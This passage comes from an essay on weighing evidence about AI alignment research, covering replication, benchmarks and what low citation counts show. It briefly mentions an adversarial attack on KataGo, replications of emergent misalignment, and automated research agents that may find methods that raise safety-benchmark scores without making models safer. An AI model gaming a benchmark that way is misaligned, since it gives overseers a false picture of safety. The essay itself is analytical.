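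Replication depends less on opinion than citation counts and referees' decisions do. Human players repeated the attack on KataGo, and several groups reproduced emergent misalignment, though not in every model. A theorem needs its proof checked instead, and an argument about what future AI systems will want may contain nothing to replicate.

Benchmarks can sometimes replace human judgement altogether. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that proposed training methods, tried them on small models, and kept improving whatever scored best on safety benchmarks. Anthropic considered this safer than relying on people to judge the agents' work, since people can miss mistakes. But it acknowledged that the benchmarks only approximate real-world misalignment. An agent that tries many methods may find one that improves the score without making the model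 much safer.

These kinds of evidence are unreliable for different reasons, so agreement between them is more convincing than a good result on any one. The attack on KataGo has been used and replicated, and a conference accepted the paper describing it. Logical induction has a refereed paper and one enthusiastic expert reviewer, but apparently no practical use so far.

### What a low citation count shows

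A low citation count should usually lower one's opinion of a paper only a little. Suppose a useful paper in some field has a 40% chance of getting fewer than five citations in three years, and a weak paper has an 80% chance. If a reader initially thought a paper equally likely to be useful or weak, learning that it got fewer than five citations in that time should lower the probability that it is useful from 50% to 33%.

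A low citation count is more informative if the paper is several years old, appears in Google Scholar, and is on a subject many people publish about. If those people have read the paper and don't use it, they probably found little in it that helps them. Even then, the count doesn't show that the paper contains a mistake, and it can't measure the paper's influence inside companies.

An organisation's whole record can be much stronger evidence than a single paper. Suppose it has ten papers like the one in the example, either all useful or all weak, and all ten have fewer than five citations. If the low counts have independent causes, the probability that the papers are useful falls from 50% to about 0.1%. But if all ten are missing from Google Scholar, their counts would be low whatever their quality, so the probability stays at 50%.

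Thelwall and colleagues expected average citation counts to be much more reliable than individual counts, provided that the counts don't share a bias. They thought a small department might be large enough for a reliable average in fields where citations match quality well, while other fields would need a very large department. Most alignment nonprofits are no bigger than a small department, and many of their papers share disadvantages such as a small field or unfamiliar vocabulary.

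An average can also hide a single important result. A nonprofit that produces nine forgettable papers and a tenth that changes how companies train AI has done more good than a nonprofit with ten moderately cited papers. For an organisation like MIRI after 2018, which kept most of its results private, a low count mainly reflects the decision not to publish. But if a nonprofit has published dozens of indexed papers on a busy subject such as interpretability, and other researchers have ignored nearly all of them for years, the lack of a venue isn't a reasonable explanation.
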